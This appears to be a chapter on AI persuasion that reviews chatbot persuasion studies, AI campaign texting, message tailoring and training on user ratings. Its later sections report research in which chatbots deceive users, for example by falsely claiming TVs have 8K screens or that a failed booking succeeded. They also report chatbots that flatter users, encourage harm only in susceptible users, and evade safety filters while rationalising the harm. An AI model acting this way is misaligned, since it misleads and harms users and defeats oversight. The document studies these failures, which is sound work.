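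A campaign can get a similar gain without these methods. Prompting the chatbot to use facts raised persuasion from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and any deployer can add that instruction to its system prompt. The prompt also beat strategies based on psychological theory. Telling the chatbot to appeal to the person's moral values, or to use "deep canvassing", in which canvassers listen at length and exchange personal experiences, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Giving the chatbot information about the person added only a small gain. The next section covers tailoring to groups.

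These models are now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has become more persuasive than human experts in text conversations.

### More claims, and more of them false

In tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots that made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than ten under other prompts.

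They then had a language model with web search check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but most of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the prompt to use facts, the accurate share of GPT-4o's claims fell from 78% to 62%. The reward model lowered accuracy by about two percentage points in open models. A chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training moved opinions by 15.9 points. It made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, or six or seven claims. The average conversation in the study had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one claim.

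OpenAI's own training had a larger effect than the reward model. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The later version is apparently the one that OpenAI's staff called GG and restored after the sycophancy episode. Training on users' preferences may have contributed to both differences, but outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI changed many things between the two versions and has not published the details.

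The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, more inaccurate claims did not go with more persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracies may arise because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

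This is fairly encouraging for a campaign that wants to be honest, because it could check its chatbot's claims and perhaps lose little persuasive power. But a score that measures only changes of opinion gives the campaign no reason to check them. Rand also warns, in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), that an argument made of accurate claims can still mislead by omission, as the utility's version B does.

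### Opinions of candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, people moved towards the candidate they had liked less. The American experiment had about 2,300 participants before the 2024 election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved potential Trump voters about four times as far as a typical advertisement does, according to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

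The researchers had instructed the chatbots to be truthful. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that arguments from facts worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities, but some of the claimed facts were wrong. Gizmodo's *Chatbots show promise in swaying voters, researchers find* reports that in every experiment, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing candidates. An AI tool judged the accuracy of the claims, according to The Spokesman-Review, so any bias in the tool would affect the comparison. If the pattern is real, chatbots told to be truthful will still make more false claims when they campaign for the right than when they campaign for the left.

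The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and according to Nature Asia (2025), the effects might not carry over to a real campaign. They had also agreed to the conversation, whereas most voters never ask a chatbot to argue against their preferred candidate.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an opinion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a field experiment with a chatbot they built to resemble ChatGPT. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it, and after four weeks of ordinary use, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally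 and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Velez and colleagues measured changes in opinion in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's views differ to begin with. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. They also measured support for a payment of $1,500 a month in an imaginary referendum. The open conversation changed the result by 21 percentage points. The covert persuasion changed it by one point, which could easily be due to chance.

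The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, even though Velez and colleagues had picked a topic related to work, money and AI and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end.

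The scarcity of openings to mention the subject can explain only part of the gap between the covert and open effects. If the whole covert effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Most of them saw only a few passing remarks, sometimes weeks before the final survey, whereas the open-conversation group answered immediately after discussing the subject at length. An earlier test on the same platform indicates how fast such an effect fades. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that, for a random half, presented it favourably. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later.

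Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies, since no chatbot can force its users into a debate. This is convincing for general-purpose chatbots, whose users rarely bring up any given policy. It applies less well to a chatbot with a narrow job, such as the utility's, because customers bring up the price rise themselves and the chatbot can devote its whole answer to it. A campaign's text-message agent falls between the two, because the campaign picks the subject but there is no conversation unless the voter replies.

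### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for the House of Representatives in West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). His campaign still used AI chatbots to text voters because he wanted people to feel that someone was listening to them. According to CBS News, his was one of a growing number of campaigns that experimented with such agents before the November elections.

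A campaign first gives the vendor its material, such as the candidate's biography, policies and events. One vendor, Convos, builds its agents entirely from a candidate's website, past remarks or favourite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). Convos advises campaigns to say one sentence in the opening text, introduce themselves and ask a question. The agent replies to voters within 30 seconds, in any language, and can hold thousands of conversations a day. NPR reports that the agent records what each voter cares about and the campaign uses these records to shape its later messages. Some agents only answer questions and collect concerns, while others also try to change people's minds.

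Nobody knows how many campaigns did this, partly because vendors' clients prefer not to talk about it. Convos told NPR that it had helped ten campaigns in 2025, wanted more than 100 in 2026, and had about half that many by July. Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats. Eric Wilson, who trains Republican campaigns to use it, thinks Democrats hesitate because of AI's effects on the environment and jobs.

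#### What the vendors' figures mean

Marty Santalucia, a partner at the vendor Vector Political, told NPR that the company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had "over 20,000 to 30,000 conversations", or about one per 100 texts. But he also said 5% to 10% of people respond, which would mean 125,000 to 250,000 responses if each text went to a different person.

Several explanations are possible. The company may have texted the same people repeatedly, or the 2.5 million may include the agent's own replies. Many responses may also have been requests to stop. Vector Political may also count only longer exchanges as conversations. Santalucia said that 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. That would be 12,500 to 50,000 people, a range that includes his figure. NPR doesn't report how the company defines a conversation, so a campaign comparing vendors would have to ask.

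Even the lower figure measures activity, which the company could increase without persuading anyone. Santalucia also said that some people talk to the agent "for hours", but they may be fascinated, lonely or trying to make it say something embarrassing. Meta's BlenderBot is a reason for caution, since selecting for any reply at all made that chatbot more controversial and less friendly.

If each of 25,000 conversations had four times the effect of a presidential advertisement in a survey, or about three percentage points, Vector Political's clients would together gain about 750 votes. About 300 would remain after a month if the effect faded as quickly as it did in Britain. This could decide a very close local race, and effects may be larger for little-known candidates, as they were for advertisements. But this rough estimate is generous, because it assumes that a text exchange on a phone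 works as well as a paid conversation in a survey, and that none of the people who replied already supported the candidate.

Ordinary campaign texts mostly aim to increase turnout, and they raise it only slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. The finding doesn't show how well an agent that answers questions would do.

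#### Listening at scale

Supporters stress what campaigns can learn. "We're listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before," Santalucia told NPR, and Wilson expects campaigns to become more responsive. Tom Carroll, the co-founder of Convos, told Deseret News that his product is just as much a tool for voters, who can text the number again at any time during the campaign. Unlike a leaflet, these tools can answer a voter's question about a candidate's position on school funding at midnight, in Vietnamese if necessary, and they let a campaign with few volunteers answer everyone who writes.

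As with thumbs ratings, though, the people who respond may not be typical. If 1% of texts lead to a conversation, the campaign hears from an unusually talkative minority. The agent's opening question also influences the topics people raise. If the agent asks about taxes, many people will reply about taxes, and a summary of the conversations will list taxes as a leading concern. A campaign could partly correct for this by randomly varying the opening question and comparing its summaries with an ordinary poll.

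Voters can't see how a campaign uses what they tell it. If many of them worry about hospital closures, the candidate might develop a policy on hospitals or just mention hospitals more often in texts. The next text voters receive could look the same in either case.

#### The critics' case

Josh Justice, chief executive of the political texting company Peerly, told NPR that he considers it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. He thinks a disclaimer would help a lot but would defeat such texting's original purpose of putting people in touch with each other. Convos encourages campaigns to disclose the AI in the first message, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, and a few states require disclosure.

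Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win works for progressive groups, worries that an agent could give false information, or that someone could get it to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. False information is likely to become a greater risk if campaigns tune their agents to be persuasive, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that this kind of tuning made models less accurate. An agent that can use only the candidate's own material may invent less, but it will also leave out whatever the candidate prefers not to mention.

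Voters may dislike being contacted by AI. Stefanie Party, who lives in Cleveland and gets up to five political texts a day, told NPR that even with a helpful AI she would have no idea who was on the other side. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) examined this reaction in the United States and Britain by asking people to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. It reports a penalty for using AI. People may react differently to a real text than to an imagined one, but a campaign that counts only replies would miss any such penalty among people who don't reply.

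To find out whether its agent wins votes, a campaign could use the design that Coppock, Green and Porter applied to digital advertisements. It would text voters in a random half of its precincts and compare the official results with those in the other half. If the effect were as small as that of most political messages, the test would probably need more precincts than a single House district contains, so several campaigns would have to pool their results.

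## Different messages for different groups

A campaign that texts voters in half of its precincts learns the average effect of its texts. The average may not show that one text works best on retired homeowners and another on students. A campaign that finds this difference can send each group the text that works best on them. A *segment* is a group of people who get a different message because of shared traits or past behaviour.

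### How pooled reactions become segments

To create segments, a deployer runs an A/B test, estimates each version's effect separately within each group, and gives each group the version that did best there. Harukawa (2021) used this approach shortly before the 2020 American election. Each survey respondent saw one of five advertisements, chosen at random, and then rated Joe Biden and Donald Trump. A model trained on their answers predicted how favourably a person with given traits would rate Biden after each advertisement, so that it could pick one for the next person.

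Suppose half of the water utility's customers are tenants and half are homeowners. The utility randomly gives some customers version A and others version B, which leaves out the debt. A control group gets no explanation. Compared with that group, the share of customers who approve of the utility rises by these amounts:

| | Tenants | Homeowners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A for everyone | 4 points | 1 point | 2.5 points |
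| Version B for everyone | 1 point | 3 points | 2 points |
| Each group's best version | 4 points | 3 points | 3.5 points |

The gain from tailoring is the average of each group's best effect minus the best single message's average effect:

gain = Σ w(g) × max e(m, g) − max Σ w(g) × e(m, g)

Here w(g) is group g's share of the customers, e(m, g) is the effect of message m on that group, and "max" means the highest value any message achieves. For the utility, the gain is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1 point, a 40% improvement.

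Tailoring helps only if different messages work best on different groups. If version B moved homeowners by just half a point, version A would be the best choice for both groups and tailoring would gain nothing, even though version A would still work four times as well on tenants as on homeowners. In experiments by Coppock and colleagues, presidential advertisements moved all kinds of voters by similar small amounts, which, as Harukawa points out, seems to leave little room for targeting.

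The utility also has to know who is a tenant. If it guesses correctly for 75% of each group, tenants gain 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25 points and homeowners gain 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5 points. The average is 2.875, so more than half of the benefit of sending separate versions is lost. With accuracy q, the average is 1 + 2.5q, which is lower than the 2.5 points from sending everyone version A if q is below 60%.

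Tailoring messages to smaller groups takes more data. The utility's earlier test needed about 75,000 customers to detect a small difference in thumbs ratings. Four yes-or-no traits divide customers into 16 groups, and an equally precise test in each would take 1.2 million customers. A statistical model can reduce that number by assuming that similar groups react alike, but with little data per group it will often pick a version that scored well there by chance.

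Targeting on fewer traits can also shrink the gain. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* estimated how well different messages would steer people towards efficient light bulbs, using a score on which lower is better. With the 20 most influential traits, targeting scored 1.84 and the best uniform message 1.88. With only ten traits, the scores were 1.86 and 1.87. An improvement of 0.01 can correspond to a drop of more than 0.5% in energy use, so even a small advantage may be worth having.

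### Groups that nobody defined

A deployer can segment its customers without planning to. A reward model like Meta's scores each answer for its situation, x, which in a chatbot can include the customer's question, their earlier messages and a stored profile. Training that raises the average score therefore favours whichever answer scores best for each x. This has the same effect as choosing the best version in each column of the utility's table, with a column for every kind of customer the model can tell apart.

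Customers often reveal which groups they belong to in the conversation. A customer who writes "my landlord says" is probably a tenant, and one who complains about privatisation has stated a belief. Dialect and spelling can hint at someone's region, age or schooling. If people with different writing styles tend to reward different versions of a message, training can lead the model to choose a version based on the user's style. The utility would then be treating groups of customers differently without anyone there having approved or documented the groups.

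*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a chatbot's answers change when it has information about the user. Thirty-eight American college students used a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five language models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it contained no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

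Each model answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile distilled from that history:

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
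| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Part of this effect did not depend on knowledge of the user. When the researchers replaced the students' conversations with unrelated synthetic ones of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. If so, a deployer could make its chatbot much more agreeable by adding a request for personalised answers to the system prompt, even though such a request sounds like good customer service.

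Two of the models explained a possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access to the conversation history made no significant difference on average. But when a model inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it could not infer them at all. So the models gave people with different politics different explanations of the same topic, though nobody asked them to and the students didn't state their views in the question.

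The researchers did not train any model on approval, so the experiment can't show that approval caused the flattery, although Jain and colleagues note that earlier work often attributes it to training on users' preferences. The sample was small, and the researchers built their own memory system because they couldn't inspect the commercial ones. A language model judged the personal advice and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change, which suggests that developers can give a model background about the user without making it more sycophantic.

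### Whether tailored messages persuade more

The best evidence for planned segments comes from an experiment that Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues published in 2023. MIT News' *Study* describes its two phases. In the first, more than 23,000 Americans either watched one of many video advertisements about an immigration bill or universal basic income, or received only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a model that matched advertisements to people. In the second phase, more than 5,000 new participants saw the advertisement the model matched to them, a random one, or the one that had done best overall.

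Advertisements matched on a single trait, such as party affiliation, were about 70% more persuasive than the best single advertisement. The second phase used new people, so chance results in the first phase could not inflate that figure. Matching on more traits, up to four, brought no further benefit, perhaps because the extra differences between groups were too small for the model to learn reliably.

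The advantage of targeting depended heavily on the subject. On immigration, targeting had more than twice the effect of the best single message, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, so the advantage on basic income must have been smaller. In another experiment, Tappin and colleagues also varied which issue each person saw an advertisement about, and targeting was no better than showing everyone the same well-tested advertisement.

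Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, got a less favourable result. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. For some participants, GPT-4 then wrote a 200-word argument based on one to nine of these facts. Others read an argument that GPT-4 had written without any personal information, or one tailored to false information. The table shows how many percentage points each type of argument added to support for a position, compared with a control group that read nothing:

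| Issue | Tailored to true facts | Generic | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The average difference between the tailored and generic arguments could be due to chance, but on China and NATO the tailored ones did significantly worse. Using nine facts was no better than using one.

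#### Why the studies disagree

Tappin and colleagues chose among finished advertisements based on how similar people had already reacted to them. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 tailor arguments to particular kinds of people, such as a 50-year-old Catholic nurse, without data on how such people respond. They suggest that GPT-4 may have been wrong about what these groups believe, or may have reduced each group to its most common opinion and so written stereotyped arguments. Another possibility is that the best argument for a policy depends little on who reads it.

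David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company selling products learns who bought them and can keep improving its targeting, while a campaign rarely finds out how anyone voted. A deployer with a busy chatbot is in a better position than either. A utility whose chatbot is rated every day, for example, could use Tappin and colleagues' method to measure how each customer group reacts, and keep updating the results.

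The choice of trait also matters. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring a message to a trait won't make it more persuasive if the person doesn't consider that trait important. Being 50 may have nothing to do with someone's opinion of NATO. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their own result doesn't rule out gains from other kinds of personalisation.

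Matching messages to psychological traits has given better results, though often on an easier measure. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match messages to people's personalities and moral values in four studies with 1,788 participants in total. People rated the matched messages as more persuasive, and in some tests said they would pay or donate more. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports similar results for political advertisements matched to personality, and estimates that removing a typical mismatch would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. But "persuaded" here means rating the advertisement as persuasive, which people can do without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes, and cites experiments in which a chatbot's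 emotional style changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

Comparing tailored messages with mismatched ones can also overstate the benefit of tailoring. In the utility example, sending each group the wrong version raises approval by one point, which is 2.5 points less than sending each group the right one. But the utility would otherwise send everyone version A, and tailoring beats that by only one point. Similarly, in Hackenburg and Margetts' study, correctly tailored arguments scored higher on average than wrongly tailored ones but lower than generic ones.

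*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* describes a widely cited study by Salvi and colleagues (2025) of debates with 900 participants. GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of persuading that opponent than a human without the information. This comparison changes both the debater and the information, so it can't show how much the information contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of personal information in their British experiments and found that it added only 0.4 points.

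Newer work has not settled the question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly used personalisation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that correctly personalised donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of its two studies. Wrongly personalised appeals consistently did worst. A wrong guess could therefore do the utility more harm than the table suggests, because a homeowner who gets a letter about landlords will notice that it was meant for someone else.

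A deployer can expect a modest gain from tailoring messages to a few broad groups if it has measured how each group reacts and the groups prefer different messages. There is much weaker evidence that an AI system can write an effective personal message from a list of demographic facts.

### Objections to tailoring, and the case for it

A small gain in persuasion can still do harm if it depends on telling different groups things that don't fit together. A candidate could promise lower taxes to one group and better-funded hospitals to another without explaining to either how both are possible. Each voter might find the message reasonable, but the winner would have no clear mandate. A German development agency, quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, warns that targeting can distort mandates because campaigns emphasise what each voter cares about instead of the party's priorities.

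Such contradictions are hard to expose when nobody can see all the messages. The Security Distillery's *Online Political Microtargeting in the United States* notes that campaigns may use thousands of variations of an advertisement and don't publish a database of them, so journalists struggle to check whether a campaign is honest. Checking a chatbot is even harder because it writes a new answer in every private conversation. If the utility told tenants but not homeowners about the debt, a homeowner could object only after comparing answers with a tenant.

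Tailoring can also direct pressure at people who are less able to resist it. PsyPost describes research on online messages that discouraged Americans from voting. Non-white voters in battleground-state counties with large minority populations received a disproportionate share of them. This kind of targeting can happen even if nobody chooses a target. If the utility scored its chatbot on how quickly people paid, the chatbot might learn to mention disconnection to customers who sound frightened. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lonely user whose chatbot brings up their introversion to make them depend on it.

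Telling people about the targeting may not protect them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three studies in which a pop-up warned people that a political advertisement might be tailored to their personality. The tailored advertisements kept their persuasive advantage despite the warning.

But sending everyone the same message has drawbacks too. A single letter to all the utility's customers would have to explain landlords' duties to homeowners and pipe maintenance to tenants, and many people would stop reading before reaching the part that concerned them. Someone who reads English with difficulty needs shorter sentences or a translation, and an accountant may want the figures. In public health, *Empowering AI assisted clinical drug development* describes skin cancer videos aimed at American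 states where many people use tanning beds, and a flu vaccination campaign that got high engagement when people could choose their native language. Few people would call either manipulative. Jain and colleagues argue that a chatbot can take account of a user's self-image or politics and still offer criticism or another point of view.

### A test for different wording and different claims

Whether tailoring is acceptable thus depends largely on what differs between the versions. The utility could check this in four steps:

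1. List every claim in each version, including reasons, figures, promises and warnings, and ignore tone, length and order.
2. Mark the claims that appear in one version but not in the other.
3. For each marked claim, ask whether it concerns only the group that received it. If it does, the difference is one of relevance.
4. If the claim concerns both groups, either add it to the other version or justify leaving it out to the people who won't see it.

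| What tenants read | What homeowners read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "We borrowed money and now have to pay it back" | "The increase also covers debt repayments" | Same claim in different words |
| "Your landlord may pay this bill" | "You are responsible for leaks on your property" | Different claims, each relevant to one group |
| Repairs and debt | Repairs only | Different claims about the same price rise |

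The last row shows the tailoring that gained the utility its extra point of approval. Homeowners also pay the new price, so the debt concerns them as much as tenants, and the utility would have to tell them about it. It could still look for an explanation that homeowners find clearer.

Software can do much of the comparison. Argyle and colleagues used machine learning to map the main arguments in every message in their experiments, and confirmed that the facts and claims were the same in all versions and only the presentation differed, according to PsyPost (2026). Their customised messages would therefore pass the test. The AI-written messages moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear gain from customising them. If honest changes of wording usually add so little, a system rewarded for approval will gain more by changing the claims, although one pair of experiments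 is not enough to establish that.

A chatbot has no fixed versions to compare, so the utility would need to sample its answers. If 85% of the answers to tenants mentioned the debt but only 40% of those to homeowners did, the chatbot would be treating the groups differently even if nobody had told it to. The utility could also ask the same question many times, changing only the customer's dialect, stated beliefs or memory profile, and compare the chatbot's claims with those it makes without any information about the customer. Jain and colleagues suggest that models might use a similar comparison to detect when they are mirroring a user.

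A list of claims can miss differences in emphasis. Two answers may both mention the debt, one in its opening sentence and the other at the end of a long paragraph about new pipes. To catch this, the utility could compare how tenants and homeowners answer the follow-up question about why their bill went up. If most tenants answered "debt and repairs" and most homeowners answered "repairs", the two groups would have understood the increase differently, even though both versions contained the same claims.

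## When optimised messages become misleading

A homeowner who has read only about repairs may leave the chat satisfied, because people rate an answer on what they believe at the time. Suppose the utility asks every customer for a rating, 70% approve of version B and 60% approve of version A, and anyone who learns about the debt stops approving of version B. If a share f of version B's readers know about the debt when they rate it, its approval is 70% × (1 − f), which is higher than version A's as long as f is below one in seven. At the end of the chat f is close to zero, so version B gets the higher rating. If a newspaper has covered the debt six months later and 30% of readers know about it, version B's approval would be 49%, below version A's 60%.

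### Ratings that come before the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, state this incentive formally. In simplified form, they distinguish two sums:

value when rated = Σ b(s) × U(s)

value in fact = Σ p(s) × U(s)

When a person rates a conversation, the value they expect from their choice is Σ b(s)U(s), while its actual expected value is Σ p(s)U(s). Here s is a possible state of the world, U(s) is how well the choice turns out in that state, b(s) is the probability the person gives to s after the conversation, and p(s) is its actual probability. A chatbot can raise the first sum without changing the second by changing what the person believes. Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has the sharp 8K screen they want and −1 if it doesn't, and it doesn't. If a false answer raises the customer's confidence that it has the screen from 10% to 90%, the value they expect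 rises from −0.8 to 0.8, but the actual value stays at −1.

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop with three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer. It asked questions, decided whether to buy a product, and said which of two conversations had been more helpful. The researchers trained small Llama chatbots on about 10,000 such comparisons. They scored the outcome at −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked what they needed, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 if the product was suitable, depending on its price.

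As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their true results got worse. With Llama 2, the average true result fell below zero, so on average customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. Satisfaction and true results also diverged when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

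The researchers then let the simulated customer learn how the purchase turned out before rating the conversation. Satisfaction and actual results now rose together. Since the main change was in what the rater knew, this is good evidence that the timing of the rating had caused the deception. The outcome shown to the customer can even be another model's guess, as long as the chatbot's answer can't influence it. Liang and colleagues also report better results and higher satisfaction among real participants in an online study.

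The remedy works only if customers can see the outcome. Someone who buys the wrong television will notice when they switch it on, but a water customer could pay the higher bill for years without learning about the debt.

### Messages that change what people want

Learning the facts doesn't help much if the messages have also changed what the person cares about. Customers who hear for years that price rises pay for pipes may come to see the debt as a side issue, and approve of version B even after they learn what it left out. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem with a model in which a person judges each of the AI's actions by their current state of mind, which the action can change.

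In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob values this at −100. But the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at +100. If showing him nothing counts as zero, H exposures in a row add up to:

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

A system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions over three or more steps should therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. By the standards Bob started with, the total over H steps is −100 × H.

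Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's successive judgements should count. Four of them show the difficulty:

| Whose judgement counts | Best action towards Bob | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Convert him, given at least three steps | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | Convert him, even with one step | Ignores what he wanted before |
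| Bob's at the start | Leave him alone, or keep him a conspiracy theorist if he already was one | Can lock people into their old views |
| Every Bob's, with each better off than without the AI | Do nothing | Can rule out almost any useful action |

The other four also either permit influence the person may not want or make the system too cautious to be useful. Ordinary training on human ratings most resembles the second row, because people judge a reply after it has affected them.

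Optimising over a longer period solves only part of the problem. Clickbait raises today's clicks but reduces trust later, so a system that counts later clicks will avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer time horizons. But a longer horizon also strengthens the incentive to convert Bob. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give weight to long-term satisfaction, which should reduce flattery that people tire of but not influence that lasts.

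This argument is theoretical, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate it. They also acknowledge that the mathematics doesn't distinguish bad influence from good. Someone who dreads a language class and comes to love it could have the same scores as Bob. The model shows that a high rating can be sincere and still be a poor guide, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real chatbots.

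### Targeting the people who can be misled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that a chatbot trained on user feedback can become dishonest even when a large majority of its users are sensible and would not reward it for, say, encouraging them to take drugs. Their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones with the updated version.

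When harmful behaviour could win over every simulated user, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. In one setting it tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users marked it down if it mentioned the error. Since they couldn't see the tool, it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

The researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible in a setting where people discussed personal problems such as drug use. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those few users and kept giving the others sound advice. To see why, suppose encouragement gains one point from a susceptible user and loses one from anyone else. Encouraging everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per user (0.02 − 0.98), while encouraging only the susceptible users would gain an average of 0.02. The majority's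 ratings therefore train the chatbot to treat the majority well, but they don't protect susceptible users if it can tell the groups apart.

The model could tell which users were susceptible because each conversation came with a short description of the user, and the descriptions of susceptible users made them sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not call them gullible. In a commercial chatbot, a stored memory profile could supply similar cues.

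#### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up to 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the chatbot's scores on published safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The researchers also had GPT-4o mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that graded harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder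 for the filter to recognise as harmful.

Tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same on these tests as it had before training. Reading its reasoning would not have been a reliable check either, because when the researchers had a trained chatbot reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

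#### Whether larger models resist better

Williams and colleagues saw the same kind of harm emerge in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens studied the effect of model size more systematically in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026). They trained 11 models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three settings adapted from the earlier work. Half the users in each setting were susceptible, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

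In the therapy setting, larger models did less harm (a rank correlation of −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model did less harm than every smaller one). They got high ratings by safe means, so an incentive to mislead doesn't always make a model misleading. But larger models did more harm when people asked a general assistant whether to try something risky (0.81), and also on political questions (0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues trace the reversal to features of the settings, such as whether the chatbot acts as a therapist and whether it has to infer from a user's writing style that they want approval. A more capable model is probably better at that inference.

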